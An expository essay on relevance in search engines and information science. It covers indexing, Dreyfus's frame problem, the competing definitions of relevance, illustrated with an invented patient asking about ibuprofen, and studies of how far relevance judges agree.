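# Relevance to a user's need: what search engines show about tools without goals

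## Search engines and the problem of relevance

A search engine takes a few words from a person and returns documents likely to be relevant, meaning that they bear on what the person wants to know. Information science, the study of how people store and find documents, has debated and measured relevance since the 1950s. Philosophers use the same word when they ask how a mind or a machine picks out the few facts that matter from the many it could consider. Search engines are an odd case for both groups, because they select relevant material well although they have no needs of their own and nothing is relevant to them. If a tool with nothing at stake can do this for search, perhaps such tools could also handle much less tidy problems. Whether that follows matters to people who would like capable AI without goals of its own.

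### What happens in a search

When someone types *pipeline leaks* into a search engine, most of the work has already been done. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, has downloaded the pages, and other software has built an index that lists, for each word, the documents containing it. Without an index, the engine would have to scan every page for each query. That is fine for Shakespeare's collected works, which run to a little under a million words, as Christopher Manning and colleagues note in *An example information retrieval problem*, a section of their textbook, but it soon becomes impractical for larger collections. For a million documents of a thousand words each, a table with a row for each distinct word and a column for each document would have half a trillion cells. At least 99.8 percent of them would be empty, so the index keeps only the filled ones.

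The lookup is simple enough to do by hand, and it doesn't depend on what the texts are about. The textbook's example is a search for Shakespeare's plays that contain the words Brutus and Caesar but not Calpurnia. For a set of six plays, each word has a row of six digits, with a 1 where the play contains the word and a 0 where it doesn't. Brutus gives 110100 and Caesar gives 110111. Calpurnia occurs only in the second play, so "not Calpurnia" gives 101111. The result has a 1 only where all three rows have a 1. That gives 100100, which stands for *Antony and Cleopatra* and *Hamlet*.

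Matching alone would give the person with the pipeline query a large, unsorted set of pages, so the engine also scores each document and lists the highest first. *The web, the home and the search engine* (Robertson, 2012) explains that the system gives some words more weight than others, in both documents and queries, and estimates how likely each document is to be an appropriate response. Researchers had studied this kind of ranking since the 1960s, but working systems adopted it only at the very end of the 1980s. Before then, a loosely worded subject search could return thousands of items in no useful order, and a slightly too strict one returned nothing. Google outlines its present service in the same way (crawling, indexing, serving) and adds that the user's location and device also affect the results.

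A query expresses only part of a person's information need, which is what they lack and would have to learn to get on with a task or question. A homeowner who smells gas and a student comparing steel pipes with plastic ones could type the same two words, and a page about a "pipeline rupture" might help either of them even if it doesn't contain the word *leaks*. In the late 1960s, a medical researcher who wanted a search of the database Index Medicus mailed a request to the National Library of Medicine in the United States. In Robertson's account, an expert there turned the request into a formal query on punched cards, and a computer ran it overnight. Today a searcher types the query and gets an answer at once, but no expert is there to ask what the search is for.

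### The jockey and the hay

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence from the 1960s onwards, thought that machines would fail at this sort of selection. *In Defense of Hyperlinks* (Stoner, 2004) retells an example from his book *On the Internet* (2001), in which a jockey with allergies is due to ride on a track covered in hay, and an observant bettor sees the hay and bets on someone else. A sensible list of things to check before a horse race normally covers the horse's age, its past results, the competition and the jockey, but not hay. A programmer could add hay to the list, but there would always be other oddities to add. In an earlier version, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) mentions a horse allergic to goldenrod and a jockey who has just quarrelled with the owner, and quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor on a jockey whose mother died yesterday.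 Someone recording the fact that people do less than their best after a bereavement would not think to file it under betting. Taylor adds that a machine which instead retrieved everything connected with jockeys, men and horses would end up with facts about centaurs.

The general relevance problem is how a system can pick out what matters without checking everything it knows. If it checks each fact in turn, it will not finish before the race. If it rules out whole classes of facts in advance, it will sometimes lose to a person who had the same information and noticed the hay. Philosophers often call this the frame problem, a term borrowed from a narrower puzzle of 1969 about how to represent in logic that most things stay the same when something happens. According to Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, logicians have solved that puzzle, but the wider problem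 of relevance remains. He quotes Ronald de Sousa's description of the paradox that one would apparently have to examine everything to know what one may ignore.

People usually get around this paradox. One of Seager's exceptions is a man who cleaned gasoline tankers for a living and lit a cigarette lighter to see how full a tank was. Such mistakes are rare enough to be remarkable, and a theory of the mind needs to explain why. *What active inference still can't do*, a 2025 paper, finds that no theory in cognitive science accounts for this ability, including active inference, a recent theory of the brain that its supporters had offered as a solution. Even so, a machine could perform well without anyone being able to explain how. Seager does offer evidence about performance, but some of it concerns GPT-3, a 2020 language model that named Queen Elizabeth as the American president in 1600. Such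 failures are a poor guide to the models of 2026.

Taylor offers a reason, which Dreyfus adopts, to think that only a being with concerns can solve the problem of relevance. A concern here is something that matters to the system itself, because things can go well or badly for it. Taylor argues that a person with a concern never has to select what is relevant as a separate step. For someone who has fallen among thugs, being afraid already consists in seeing the bulge in a man's pocket as a threat, so they don't have to notice the bulge first and then work out whether it is important. Similarly, a bettor who wants to pick the winner reads the obituary of the jockey's mother as bad news for the race. On Taylor's account, a machine would retrieve the death along with the news that the jockey's second cousin has become a dogcatcher, and would then have to test both for their effect on the result.

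Dreyfus argues that adding rules about relevance does not help, because the rules are more facts, and something has to determine which of them apply. He also describes a circle in which a system must identify what sort of situation it is in to learn which features are relevant, but must already retrieve the relevant past situations to do that. De Sousa and Seager reach a related conclusion by considering the emotions, which they take to be nature's way of directing attention to what matters. Dreyfus applied his own conclusion to search engines. According to Weinberger's (2002) review, his point is that they have neither a body nor interests.

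Dreyfus and Taylor aimed most of this argument at programs that hold explicit facts and test them one by one, and it is strong against such programs. It is weaker as a proof that only concerns can solve the problem of selection, since it describes one way selection can work and shows that one rival method fails. A proof would also have to rule out the other methods.

### An argument from search engines

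Search engines look like one of those other methods, and they suggest an argument with four premises.

1. Relevance is a relation to the user's need, not to any need of the system.
2. A system can track that relation without needs of its own.
3. Search engines do so, and they have no goals.
4. What works for search extends to open-ended problems.

The conclusion is that a tool without goals can be competent at open-ended problems. This argument is reconstructed from points made by several authors and should not be attributed to any one of them.

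The first premise comes from information science. Manning and colleagues count a document as relevant if the user perceives it as containing information of value for their own information need. The definition does not include any needs of the system. Dreyfus could accept most of this, since he too holds that facts are relevant only in terms of human purposes. He disagrees with the second premise because he doubts that anything can reliably follow those purposes without sharing them.

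Stoner grants Dreyfus that search engines do not understand what they index, but replies that the people who make web pages do. When they link one page to another, they indicate that the two belong together, and a program can use that judgement without being able to make it. His example is a page complaining that *Star Trek* fan sites rarely update their news, so that reliable information is impossible to find. The page contains every word of the query "Star Trek news information", but its author, who dislikes the fan sites, has not linked to any of them, so it falls outside the cluster of sites that link to one another. A search engine that looked for such clusters could rank the page lower. Stoner proposed this engine without reporting a test of it, though he notes that Google already counted links as votes for a page's quality.

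If the third premise is true, so is the second, since whatever search engines actually do is possible. But the third premise combines two claims that need separate support. One is that search engines are relevance-competent, meaning reliably able to select what is relevant to someone. The other is that they have no goals. A "goal" can be a concern, in the sense above, or an assigned goal, which is an outcome that a user, designer or trainer sets and a system pursues by varying its means. Few people would say that a ranking program has concerns. It is less obvious that it has no assigned goals, since engineers adjust it until it scores well on some measure.

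The fourth premise has the least support. Advocates of "tool AI", software that informs people and leaves them to act, need something like it, but success at search is only one case, and Stoner's explanation of that success gives a reason for caution. His engine does well because it uses judgements people have already made. In the hay example, the bettor may be the first person to connect this jockey's allergies with the state of this track, in which case a program would have no earlier judgement to use.

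### Open-ended problems and hard ones

An open-ended problem is one whose question, relevant material or test of success is not settled at the start. This is close to what Dreyfus calls an open-structured problem, in which one has to determine which facts could be relevant, which actually are, and which are essential. In chess, it is already settled which facts could be relevant. The weight of the pieces, for example, can never matter to a move, though it may matter to someone who makes chess sets.

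Being open-ended is different from being hard, so the famous open problems in mathematics that AI systems had solved by late 2026 do not clearly support the fourth premise. The largest of these results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how far the actual number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

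Few problems are harder than the Riemann hypothesis, but almost all its terms were settled in advance. Bernhard Riemann stated the conjecture in 1859, and success meant a valid proof, which a computer could check. People still had to make sure that the theorem in Lean was the one Riemann had meant, but they had his statement to compare it with. Yates (2026) raised the need for this check in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, on the day of the announcement. The range of possibly relevant material was also limited, because only what follows from the axioms can enter a proof.

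Finding the relevant mathematics within that boundary was still a real feat, and Alpöge and Claude share the credit. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So the result does lend the fourth premise some support, for problems where a person has stated the question and a wrong guess about relevance will fail a test.

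Predicting a horse race is open in one way that the Riemann hypothesis was not, because there is no clear limit on which facts could affect the outcome. The question is still clear, and the result of the race settles it. Other problems are open in every respect. A town council wondering what to do about an ageing pipeline has yet to decide whether its question is about safety, cost or liability. That choice will change which documents are relevant, and the council members may disagree for years about whether they chose well.

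## What relevance is relative to

The first premise of the argument from search engines is that relevance is a relation to the user's need, not to any need of the system. Information scientists agree that relevance is a relation, but they define it differently. A document can be relevant under one definition but not another, and some definitions don't mention a user.

Nora, an invented patient, takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, and her knee hurts. She wants to know whether she may take ibuprofen, so she types *ibuprofen blood pressure tablets* into a search engine. Suppose that its index includes these documents:

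- a magazine article on how ibuprofen became a household painkiller
- a dictionary entry that describes lisinopril as an ACE inhibitor (one family of blood-pressure drugs) and does not mention ibuprofen
- a guideline for people on ACE inhibitors, with the advice to ask a doctor before taking an NSAID, the family of painkillers that includes ibuprofen
- a report of a trial in which ibuprofen raised the average blood pressure of patients on ACE inhibitors
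- a page of exercises for sore knees

The documents are invented too, but doctors do give this advice. NSAIDs can weaken the effect of ACE inhibitors, and the combination can harm the kidneys.

### From the subject of a query to the answer to a question

A document has topical relevance if it is about the subject of the query. The trial report is clearly relevant in this sense, and so is the guideline, provided one knows that ibuprofen is an NSAID. The magazine article covers half of the subject, and the knee exercises are not about it. The definition doesn't refer to Nora, so these judgments would be the same for a pharmacology student who typed the same words.

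Some theorists saw that as a strength. *Relevance* (Mizzaro, 1997), a history of the concept, reports that Robert Fairthorne held in 1963 that relevance should be measured only by the words in the document and the request. He thought that once the individual user counts, any text is relevant to any request from some point of view. His warning is fair, but a definition can take the user into account without admitting every point of view if it specifies which facts about the user matter.

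In 1971 William Cooper, an information scientist at Berkeley, proposed a definition of relevance based on logic instead of subject matter. He treated a yes-or-no question as a pair of statements, *r* and its denial ¬*r*. A set *M* of stored sentences is a premise set for *r* if it entails *r*, written *M* ⊨ *r*, which means that *r* must be true if everything in *M* is true. The set is minimal if removing any sentence would end the entailment. A sentence is relevant to the question if it belongs to a minimal premise set for either answer. Without the minimality requirement, a sentence giving the height of Mount Everest would be relevant to Nora's question, because any premise set would still entail its answer with that sentence added.

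Mizzaro puts the definition into symbols. For the answer *r*, a sentence *s* is relevant if and only if

∃*M* (*s* ∈ *M* ∧ *M* ⊨ *r* ∧ *M* − *s* ⊭ *r*)

In words, some set *M* of stored sentences contains *s* and entails *r*, but no longer entails *r* without *s*. The formula for ¬*r* is the same with ¬*r* in place of *r*. Neither formula requires the rest of *M* to be minimal, but for finite sets this makes no difference. One can remove the superfluous sentences one at a time, and *s* will never be among them, because no part of *M* without *s* entails the answer.

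To apply this to Nora, let F(*x*, *y*) mean that person *x* may take drug *y* without first asking a doctor. Her question is whether F(*n*, *i*) is true, where *n* is Nora and *i* is ibuprofen. Suppose the collection contains these four sentences:

| | Sentence | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | Nora takes lisinopril. | L(*n*) |
| *s*₂ | Everyone who takes lisinopril takes an ACE inhibitor. | ∀*x* (L(*x*) → A(*x*)) |
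| *s*₃ | Ibuprofen is an NSAID. | N(*i*) |
| *s*₄ | Nobody on an ACE inhibitor may take an NSAID without first asking a doctor. | ∀*x* ∀*y* ((A(*x*) ∧ N(*y*)) → ¬F(*x*, *y*)) |

*s*₁ and *s*₂ imply that Nora takes an ACE inhibitor. Together with *s*₃ and *s*₄, this implies ¬F(*n*, *i*), so the answer is no. If any one of the four is missing, the others don't settle the question, so all four are relevant. The sentence "Ibuprofen went on sale in Britain in 1969" isn't used in any such derivation, so it is irrelevant, even though it is about ibuprofen.

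Cooper counted a document as relevant if at least one of its sentences is. This is an improvement for the dictionary entry, which supplies *s*₂ without mentioning ibuprofen. But it also makes the magazine article relevant if its author mentions in passing that ibuprofen is an NSAID, along with every other page that includes the same remark. The sentences also need not be true. A post claiming that people on lisinopril may take any painkiller can serve as a premise for the answer yes. In standard logic a contradiction entails everything, so if the collection also contains a denial of that claim, the post and the denial would be relevant even to questions about Cretan history, unless *M* is required to be consistent.

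A more practical problem is that *s*₁, the fact that Nora takes lisinopril, is unlikely to be in any index. Nora knows it, but her query mentions only "blood pressure tablets". Without *s*₁ the other three sentences entail nothing about her, so by Cooper's definition none of them is relevant to her question. The trial report doesn't help either, because a rise in the average blood pressure of a group entails nothing about one particular patient.

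### Adding the person

Cooper's colleague Patrick Wilson, a philosopher who had worked as a librarian, dealt with both problems in 1973 by defining what he called situational relevance. Howard White's *Patrick Wilson* sets out the parts of this definition. The definition starts from a person's concerns, which are matters where they care which of several possible states is the actual one. Each concern gives rise to questions, and each question has a set of possible answers that the person can rank, at least partly, by preference. Wilson called this the concern set. The person also has a stock of beliefs, some of them about these matters.

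An answer from the concern set is directly relevant if it changes how strongly one of those beliefs is confirmed. Information from outside the set is indirectly relevant if it does so through an inference. In an example White adapts from Wilson, someone believes, and prefers, that their bank balance is at least $150. The statement that it is at least $150 is directly relevant. The news that their cheque for $175 has just bounced is indirectly relevant because it makes the belief much less probable.

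Wilson thus replaced entailment with inductive support, which comes in degrees. A standard way to write this, though not necessarily his own, uses probabilities. If *h* is the belief, *e* the new item and *K* the rest of what the person believes, then *e* is relevant to *h* when

P(*h* | *e*, *K*) ≠ P(*h* | *K*)

Here *K* has to leave out *e*. Otherwise the two probabilities would always be equal, and nothing Nora already knew could be relevant to her.

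Nora's concern is keeping her blood pressure under control, and *h* is her belief that it will stay under control if she takes ibuprofen for a week. The trial report lowers the probability of *h* without refuting it, so it is now relevant. *K* includes the fact that she takes lisinopril, which Cooper's definition had no place for. Her neighbour might type the same query while taking a different type of blood-pressure drug, and the dictionary entry on lisinopril would be useless to him. Relevance can also change over time. If Nora's doctor adds a diuretic next month, a page about kidney damage in people who combine an ACE inhibitor, a diuretic and an NSAID will matter much more to her than it does today.

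This definition is personal, but it doesn't make relevance a matter of opinion. White stresses that for Wilson the relation was logical, not psychological. The bounced cheque bears on the customer's balance even if the customer ignores the bank's alerts.

Situational relevance is also narrower than relevance in the everyday sense. Wilson distinguished concerns from interests. Someone with an interest wants to know about something but doesn't prefer that it be one way or another. A film fan can be curious about film noir in this way, and a student can be curious about how ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril. Neither has a concern, so situational relevance doesn't apply to them, although a search engine works for them just as it does for Nora. Premise 1 therefore can't cover all the searches people make if it requires relevance to be relative to a concern.

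### How much it helps

A document can be relevant to Nora's question and still be no use to her. Cooper himself came to distinguish logical relevance from utility in papers from 1973, which Mizzaro summarizes. He argued that search systems should be evaluated by utility, which he thought depended on factors such as a document's accuracy, credibility and recency as well as its topic.

Utility is how much a document helps a person with the task behind the query. Patrick Wilson's account of needed information suggests a way to make this exact. In White's summary, a person needs a piece of information if they would make a worse decision without it. By extension, one can define a document's utility as the difference between how things go for Nora if she reads it and how they go if she doesn't, minus the time and effort of reading it.

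On this measure, the guideline is valuable if she was about to take ibuprofen for a month, and worth nothing if her pharmacist gave her the same advice yesterday. The trial report may be the best evidence in the collection, but if she can't follow it, it won't change what she does, and she will have lost twenty minutes. The post claiming that any painkiller is fine has negative utility. The page of knee exercises may have the most utility, since it might let her do without painkillers.

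The exercises are hard to fit into one popular way of combining the definitions. Saracevic (2007), a review of work on relevance, describes a nested scheme by Dagobert Soergel. An item is topically relevant if it can help to answer the user's question, so being about the right subject is not enough. A topically relevant item is pertinent if the user can understand and use it, and a pertinent item has utility if it also tells the user something new. The exercises can't help to answer whether Nora may take ibuprofen, so they aren't topically relevant and can't have utility. They can have utility under Soergel's scheme only if her real question is what to do about her knee.

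Other theorists, including Patrick Wilson, have denied that a document must be on the topic to be useful. White quotes Wilson's remark that someone studying how young children form concepts may get no help from writings on that subject and a lot of help from writings about chimpanzees. This example and Nora's exercises both support Wilson's view. A document's subject is a good but fallible clue to whether it will help.

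### Relevant to whom, for what and when

Nearly all the definitions fit a general form that Saracevic first published in 1975. In this form, relevance is some measure of some relation between an item of information and something on the user's side, as determined by someone. The measure could be a degree or an estimate, and the relation could be fit or usefulness. The thing on the user's side may be a query, a request or a requirement for information. The person who determines relevance may be the user, a judge or an information specialist.

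The review also lists the main kinds of relevance that result from filling in the blanks differently:

| Kind of relevance | What the document is related to | An example for Nora |
|---|---|---|
| System | the query, by way of a particular algorithm | a shop's page with all four of her words on it |
| Topical | the subject | the trial report |
| Cognitive | what the user knows and can understand | a plain explanation of what an ACE inhibitor is |
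| Situational | the task or problem the user faces | the guideline |
| Affective | the user's intentions, motives and frustrations | a page that calms her worry about her tablets |

System relevance is an exception to premise 1 as stated, because it relates a document to a query and leaves out any need behind it. Some people have argued that a system always scores perfectly on it, because it retrieves exactly what the query specifies. Saracevic disagrees because different algorithms return different documents for the same query and collection, so the query alone does not determine the result. But Nora's need is still not part of the relation. The exception is harmless as long as nobody uses it to support the rest of the argument. If "relevant" just meant "ranked highly by this algorithm", search engines would select relevant documents by definition, and we could learn nothing from their success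 about whether a tool without needs can serve someone who has them.

Saracevic (1996), in *Relevance reconsidered*, adds that relevance always involves an intention and a context, and borrows from the philosopher Alfred Schutz the idea that several kinds of relevance work together. Schutz used "topical relevance" in his own sense, to mean that something stands out from its background as a problem. For Nora, this happened before she typed anything, when it occurred to her that a pill for her knee might have something to do with the pills for her blood pressure. Her query to the search engine already connected the two.

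Mizzaro's scheme is the most systematic. Mizzaro, in *How many relevances in information retrieval?*, classifies every kind of relevance along four dimensions:

- **What is relevant.** This can be a document, a surrogate for it such as a title or an abstract, or the information that the user gets from reading it.
- **To what.** This can be the user's real information need, the need as they perceive it, the request in which they express it in ordinary language, or the query they give the system.
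- **In what respect.** The topic is one respect. Another is the task the user has in hand, and a third is the context, which covers everything else that affects the search, such as what they already know and how much time they have.
- **When.** The need, the request and the query can all change during a search, and so can what the user is able to understand.

There are three options for what is relevant and four for what it is relevant to. The three respects can occur alone or in combination, which gives seven possibilities, so there are 3 × 4 × 7 = 84 kinds of relevance at any one moment. The question of whether the guideline is relevant is therefore incomplete. The guideline may be relevant to Nora's real need today with respect to topic and task, but not to her query, which doesn't contain the words "ACE inhibitor" or "NSAID".

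The difference between a real and a perceived need matters most for premise 1. Mizzaro's example is a student who has to write a paper on how artificial intelligence can help with information filtering. The student misunderstands the topic, asks for documents on information *retrieval*, and gets them. The documents match his query, his request, and what he thinks he needs, but they may be useless for the paper. An information need, as used here, corresponds to Mizzaro's real need. People can be mistaken about what they really need, and some can't state it at all.

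Mizzaro also separates relevance from a relevance judgement, which someone makes at a particular time using whatever evidence they have. One kind of relevance can therefore be used to judge another. Search systems do this on his account, using only a match in topic between a surrogate and the query to estimate whether the information will meet the real need in topic, task and context.

### The needs behind an information need

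In *On User Studies and Information Needs* (1981), T. D. Wilson (no relation to Patrick Wilson) has doubts about the word "need". He notes that psychologists recognize physiological needs, such as food and shelter, emotional needs, such as attainment, and cognitive needs, such as planning or learning a skill. Information is a means of satisfying these needs, not a further basic need. He suggests that the profession might do better to drop the term "information needs" and speak of seeking information to satisfy needs.

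His examples show why this matters. Someone who asks their boss a question may care less about the answer than about the boss's approval. In an extreme case, documents can meet a physiological need, as when a tramp on a park bench covers himself with newspapers to keep from freezing. People also make many decisions without looking for information, because it would cost too much or because they already hold a belief that seems to settle the matter.

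If T. D. Wilson is right, as he seems to be on this point, premise 1 refers to something secondary. Nora doesn't need a fact about ibuprofen the way she needs working kidneys. She wants her knee to stop hurting without coming to harm, and perhaps she also wants to be told she'll be fine. But this isn't reason enough to give up the term. A plumber's need for a wrench is secondary to the need to stop a leak, but it is still a fact that the job requires a wrench. According to White, Patrick Wilson took the same view of information, insisting that what someone needs is a factual question about means and ends, and that people often mistake wants for needs.

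Given the objection, however, we can't treat the information need as a complete account of what a document is for. An information need usually has more than one need behind it, and those needs may conflict.

### When the user is wrong

Birger Hjørland, a Danish information scientist, objects to defining relevance by the user's state of mind. In his view, relevance depends on the best available theory of the subject, so a user can be wrong about what is relevant to their own problem. Saracevic describes a 2002 paper in which Hjørland rejects studying individuals as a way to understand knowledge, and proposes to see what individuals know in its historical, cultural and social setting.

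Suppose now that Nora misunderstands her illness. She thinks that nerves cause high blood pressure and that she can feel when hers is up. She takes her lisinopril on tense days and skips it on calm ones. Today she feels calm, so she concludes that ibuprofen can't be raising her blood pressure. She marks a page about breathing exercises as highly relevant and dismisses a page explaining that most people with high blood pressure feel no symptoms.

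If relevance is whatever the user says it is, both of her verdicts are correct. Patrick Wilson's definition improves on this by treating relevance as a logical relation, so the page she dismissed is relevant because it counts against her theory. But the definition measures support relative to her own beliefs. If she is completely certain that she can feel her blood pressure, the probability of that belief is 1, and no evidence that she considers possible can lower it. The formula then makes the page irrelevant to the belief it ought to correct. When a definition takes all of a person's beliefs as given, the more firmly she holds a false belief, the less relevant the evidence against it becomes.

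His account of need avoids this result. Nora would make a better decision if she accepted that high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so she needs that information even if she is certain of the opposite. Whether a particular page has any utility for her is a separate question, because a page she won't believe will do her no good.

T. D. Wilson's objection explains Nora's behaviour well. She has an emotional need for reassurance, which the page on breathing exercises satisfies, and a physiological need to avoid a stroke, which it may do little for. But we can't tell from his list of needs which one a document should serve when they conflict. A search engine that gave her only soothing pages would still meet her emotional need very well.

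Hjørland's view gives the clearest answer. The best theory of high blood pressure is medical, and according to that theory she can't rely on her feelings, so the page she dismissed is relevant and she is mistaken. That seems right, but it leaves some questions open.

Experts can disagree about which theory is best and about what would count in its favour. Saracevic notes that Hjørland himself compared four schools of thought about knowledge (empiricism, rationalism, historicism and pragmatism) and found that each has its own criterion of relevance. An empiricist might send Nora's doctor to the trial report first, while a rationalist might prefer a model of how ibuprofen acts on the kidneys. Both approaches would probably lead to the same advice here, but they might not for a condition whose causes are disputed. In that case, "the best theory" would not determine a single set of relevant documents.

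Medical knowledge also doesn't determine what Nora wants. The best theory of a subject determines which means will serve an end, but not which end to choose. Suppose her doctor estimates that a few days of ibuprofen carry a small risk for her. She has to decide whether a week of walking without pain is worth that risk, and her answer affects whether she needs to read about safer doses or about alternatives.

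Finally, her mistake is one of the facts that determine what will help her. A good nurse who knew about it would not give her the standard guideline, but would look for a leaflet that starts with the idea that people can feel their blood pressure and explains why it's wrong. The same leaflet wouldn't help a patient who didn't have that idea. So a user's false beliefs do affect relevance, as Patrick Wilson's definition implies. They are part of the situation a document has to address, but they need not be part of the standard for judging the document.

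### What the first premise may claim

None of these definitions includes a need of the search system. Cooper's relates a sentence to a question and to the other stored sentences, and the more personal ones relate a document to someone's concerns, task or understanding. The negative half of premise 1 therefore stands. This doesn't count against Dreyfus, who disputes premise 2. When a program writes the query, we have to ask whether the results must be useful to the program or to the person it is working for, but this is still a question about which of them counts as the user.

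The positive half, that relevance is relative to "the user's need", has to be more specific. A defensible version is that a document is relevant if it would help a particular person towards one of their ends, given their situation and what they know at the time. For a curious person, the end may be simply to find something out. On this version, Nora sets only part of the standard, which is her ends, including how much risk she will accept. Which documents would serve those ends depends on how drugs act on a body like hers and what she is able to understand, and neither she nor the search engine can change that by deciding otherwise. Don Swanson, another information scientist, went further and held that a document can be objectively relevant to a request before anyone has noticed the connection.

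The user's approval is therefore usually evidence of relevance, not the standard for it. This departs from the textbook definition by Manning and colleagues, which rests on what the user perceives as valuable. Their definition is convenient because one can ask users, and it avoids having to decide whose medical theory is correct. But it would make the page on breathing exercises relevant to Nora's question about ibuprofen just because she thinks it is. Using an expert judge instead would not solve the problem, since experts make mistakes and judges often disagree about the same document.

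How good Nora's approval is as evidence depends on what she is judging. She is the best authority on whether she could follow a page, and on whether she would rather do exercises than take pills. For someone looking for a poem to enjoy, approval is practically the standard. But Nora's approval is very weak evidence that ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril, even after she has taken it. She might read the post claiming that any painkiller is fine, take ibuprofen for a week, feel no different and give the post five stars. Her blood pressure could have risen that week without her feeling it, and she would have needed a cuff to find out.

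## What studies of relevance judgements have found

No instrument measures relevance directly, so researchers test search systems by asking people to judge the documents the systems find. They have done this since the 1950s, and some have also studied the judges. The results bear on premise 2, that a system with no needs of its own can track relevance to a person, because they indicate how well people judge relevance for someone else and how close machines come to matching them.

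### From Cranfield to TREC

A test collection consists of documents, written information needs, and judgements of which documents are relevant to each need. To test a search system, researchers run it on the needs and compare its results with the judgements. The two standard measures are:

precision = relevant documents retrieved ÷ all documents retrieved

recall = relevant documents retrieved ÷ all relevant documents in the collection

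Suppose a collection contains 40 relevant documents and a system returns 20 documents, of which 15 are relevant. Its precision is 15/20 = 0.75 and its recall is 15/40 = 0.375. It could get perfect recall by returning everything, but its precision would be very low. Searchers can estimate precision by reading the results, but they can't estimate recall that way because they don't see the documents the search missed. In a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, lawyers stopped searching when they thought they had found enough, but they had found only a fifth of the relevant documents.

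Cyril Cleverdon led two series of experiments at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, that became the model for such tests. Saracevic (2008) recounts both in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*. The first compared three traditional library methods with "uniterms", single words that an indexer assigns to a document. People in 58 organisations wrote questions, each based on one document, and a search succeeded if it found that document. All four methods did about equally well, which annoyed their supporters.

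In the second series, researchers who had recently published papers in aeronautics wrote down the questions behind their work and judged how relevant a set of references was to those questions. Cleverdon's team compared 33 ways of indexing. Single words taken from the documents worked so well that the only improvements came from merging different forms of a word or merging true synonyms. This result favoured automatic indexing, because computers can index by single words without human help.

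Since 1992 the main tests of this kind have taken place at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organizes. A traditional TREC information need has three parts. For Nora, they might be:

- **Title:** ibuprofen blood pressure tablets
- **Description:** May someone who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure take ibuprofen for a sore knee?
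- **Narrative:** A relevant document gives advice or evidence about combining ibuprofen, or another NSAID, with an ACE inhibitor. Documents about only one of the two are not relevant.

The search system usually gets the title, and the judge sees all three parts. The page of knee exercises is not relevant under this narrative, although it may help Nora more than anything else in the collection.

TREC's collections are too large for anyone to judge every document, so the organizers pool the highest-ranked documents from all the competing systems. One person judges the pool for each need, and any document outside it counts as not relevant.

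Saracevic (2007) identifies five assumptions behind this procedure: relevance depends only on the topic, it is all or nothing, it doesn't depend on what other documents the person has seen, it doesn't change over time, and judges agree on it, or at least their disagreements don't affect the comparison of systems. He concludes that none of the five holds, but that tests based on them have led to much better search systems.

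### How far judges agree

Suppose judges A and B read the same 100 documents. A marks 40 as relevant, B marks 50, and 30 documents are on both lists.

| | B: relevant | B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: relevant | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| A: not relevant | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose two assessors judge the same 100 documents. Both mark 30 relevant, both reject 40, and they disagree on the other 30. Their agreement can be expressed in at least three ways, including overlap and raw agreement. Overlap is the number of documents both marked relevant divided by the number at least one marked relevant, which is 30/60 = 0.50. Raw agreement is the share of all documents on which they agreed, including those both rejected, which is (30 + 40)/100 = 0.70.

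The third measure, Cohen's kappa, allows for the agreement one would expect by chance. If A and B had marked 40 and 50 documents at random, they would both have said yes to about 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent and no to about 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent, which makes 50 percent in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. But kappa also depends on which documents the judges see. If A and B then rejected another 900 documents unrelated to the query, raw agreement would rise to 0.97 and kappa to 0.65, even though they would still disagree about the same 30 documents. Overlap would stay at 0.5.

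The first attempt to compare search systems, which C. D. Gull reported in 1956, collapsed because of disagreements about relevance. A US military agency and a company called Documentation Inc. each indexed the same documents, searched them for the same requests, and judged the results. Their judgements differed so much that they tried to reconcile them, but they still agreed on only 30.9 percent. According to Saracevic, later experimenters concluded that they should never use more than one judge per need.

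In the 1960s, Carlos Cuadra, Robert Katter and their colleagues ran a series of experiments on relevance judgements. In one, 230 psychology students rated nine abstracts against eight short statements of need. The correlation between judges was 0.41 in the least experienced of four groups and 0.44 in the most experienced, so training made little difference. Other studies have found a larger effect of expertise. The following figures all come from Saracevic's reviews, but they are only roughly comparable because the researchers did not all calculate agreement in the same way.

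| Year | Judges and task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Technical professionals judged the same reports and patent disclosures twice, a month apart | 54% with their own earlier judgements for full texts, 70% for citations |
| 1967 | 153 people in seven groups judged 16 documents on diabetes | from 40% (medical librarians who did not do searches) to 58% (medical researchers) |
| 1991 | Researchers, postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer judged 1,239 documents on cystic fibrosis | 40% |
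| 1994 | Students and librarians re-judged documents on two topics that the original users had judged | 57% and 72% with the users |
| 2006 | Ten experienced searchers judged documents for ten TREC topics | 24% |

Saracevic's tentative summary is that overlap between different groups' relevance judgements is around 30 percent, rises with expertise, and falls with each added judge. Adding judges lowers overlap simply because an extra judge can shorten the list of documents that everyone accepts but never lengthen it. He also gives 3.5 percent as the lowest overlap on record, but that figure comes from a study in which three groups searched a medical database and a physician judged what they found, so it mostly reflects differences in searching.

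Many of the disagreements concern borderline documents. In a 2002 study by Eero Sormunen, new judges rejected 25 percent of the documents that TREC's judges had accepted, and rated another 36 percent only marginally relevant. They accepted 1 percent of those that TREC's judges had rejected. In another study, students identified 45 percent of the documents that TREC counted as relevant, but 83 percent of those that a second set of judges had rated highly relevant.

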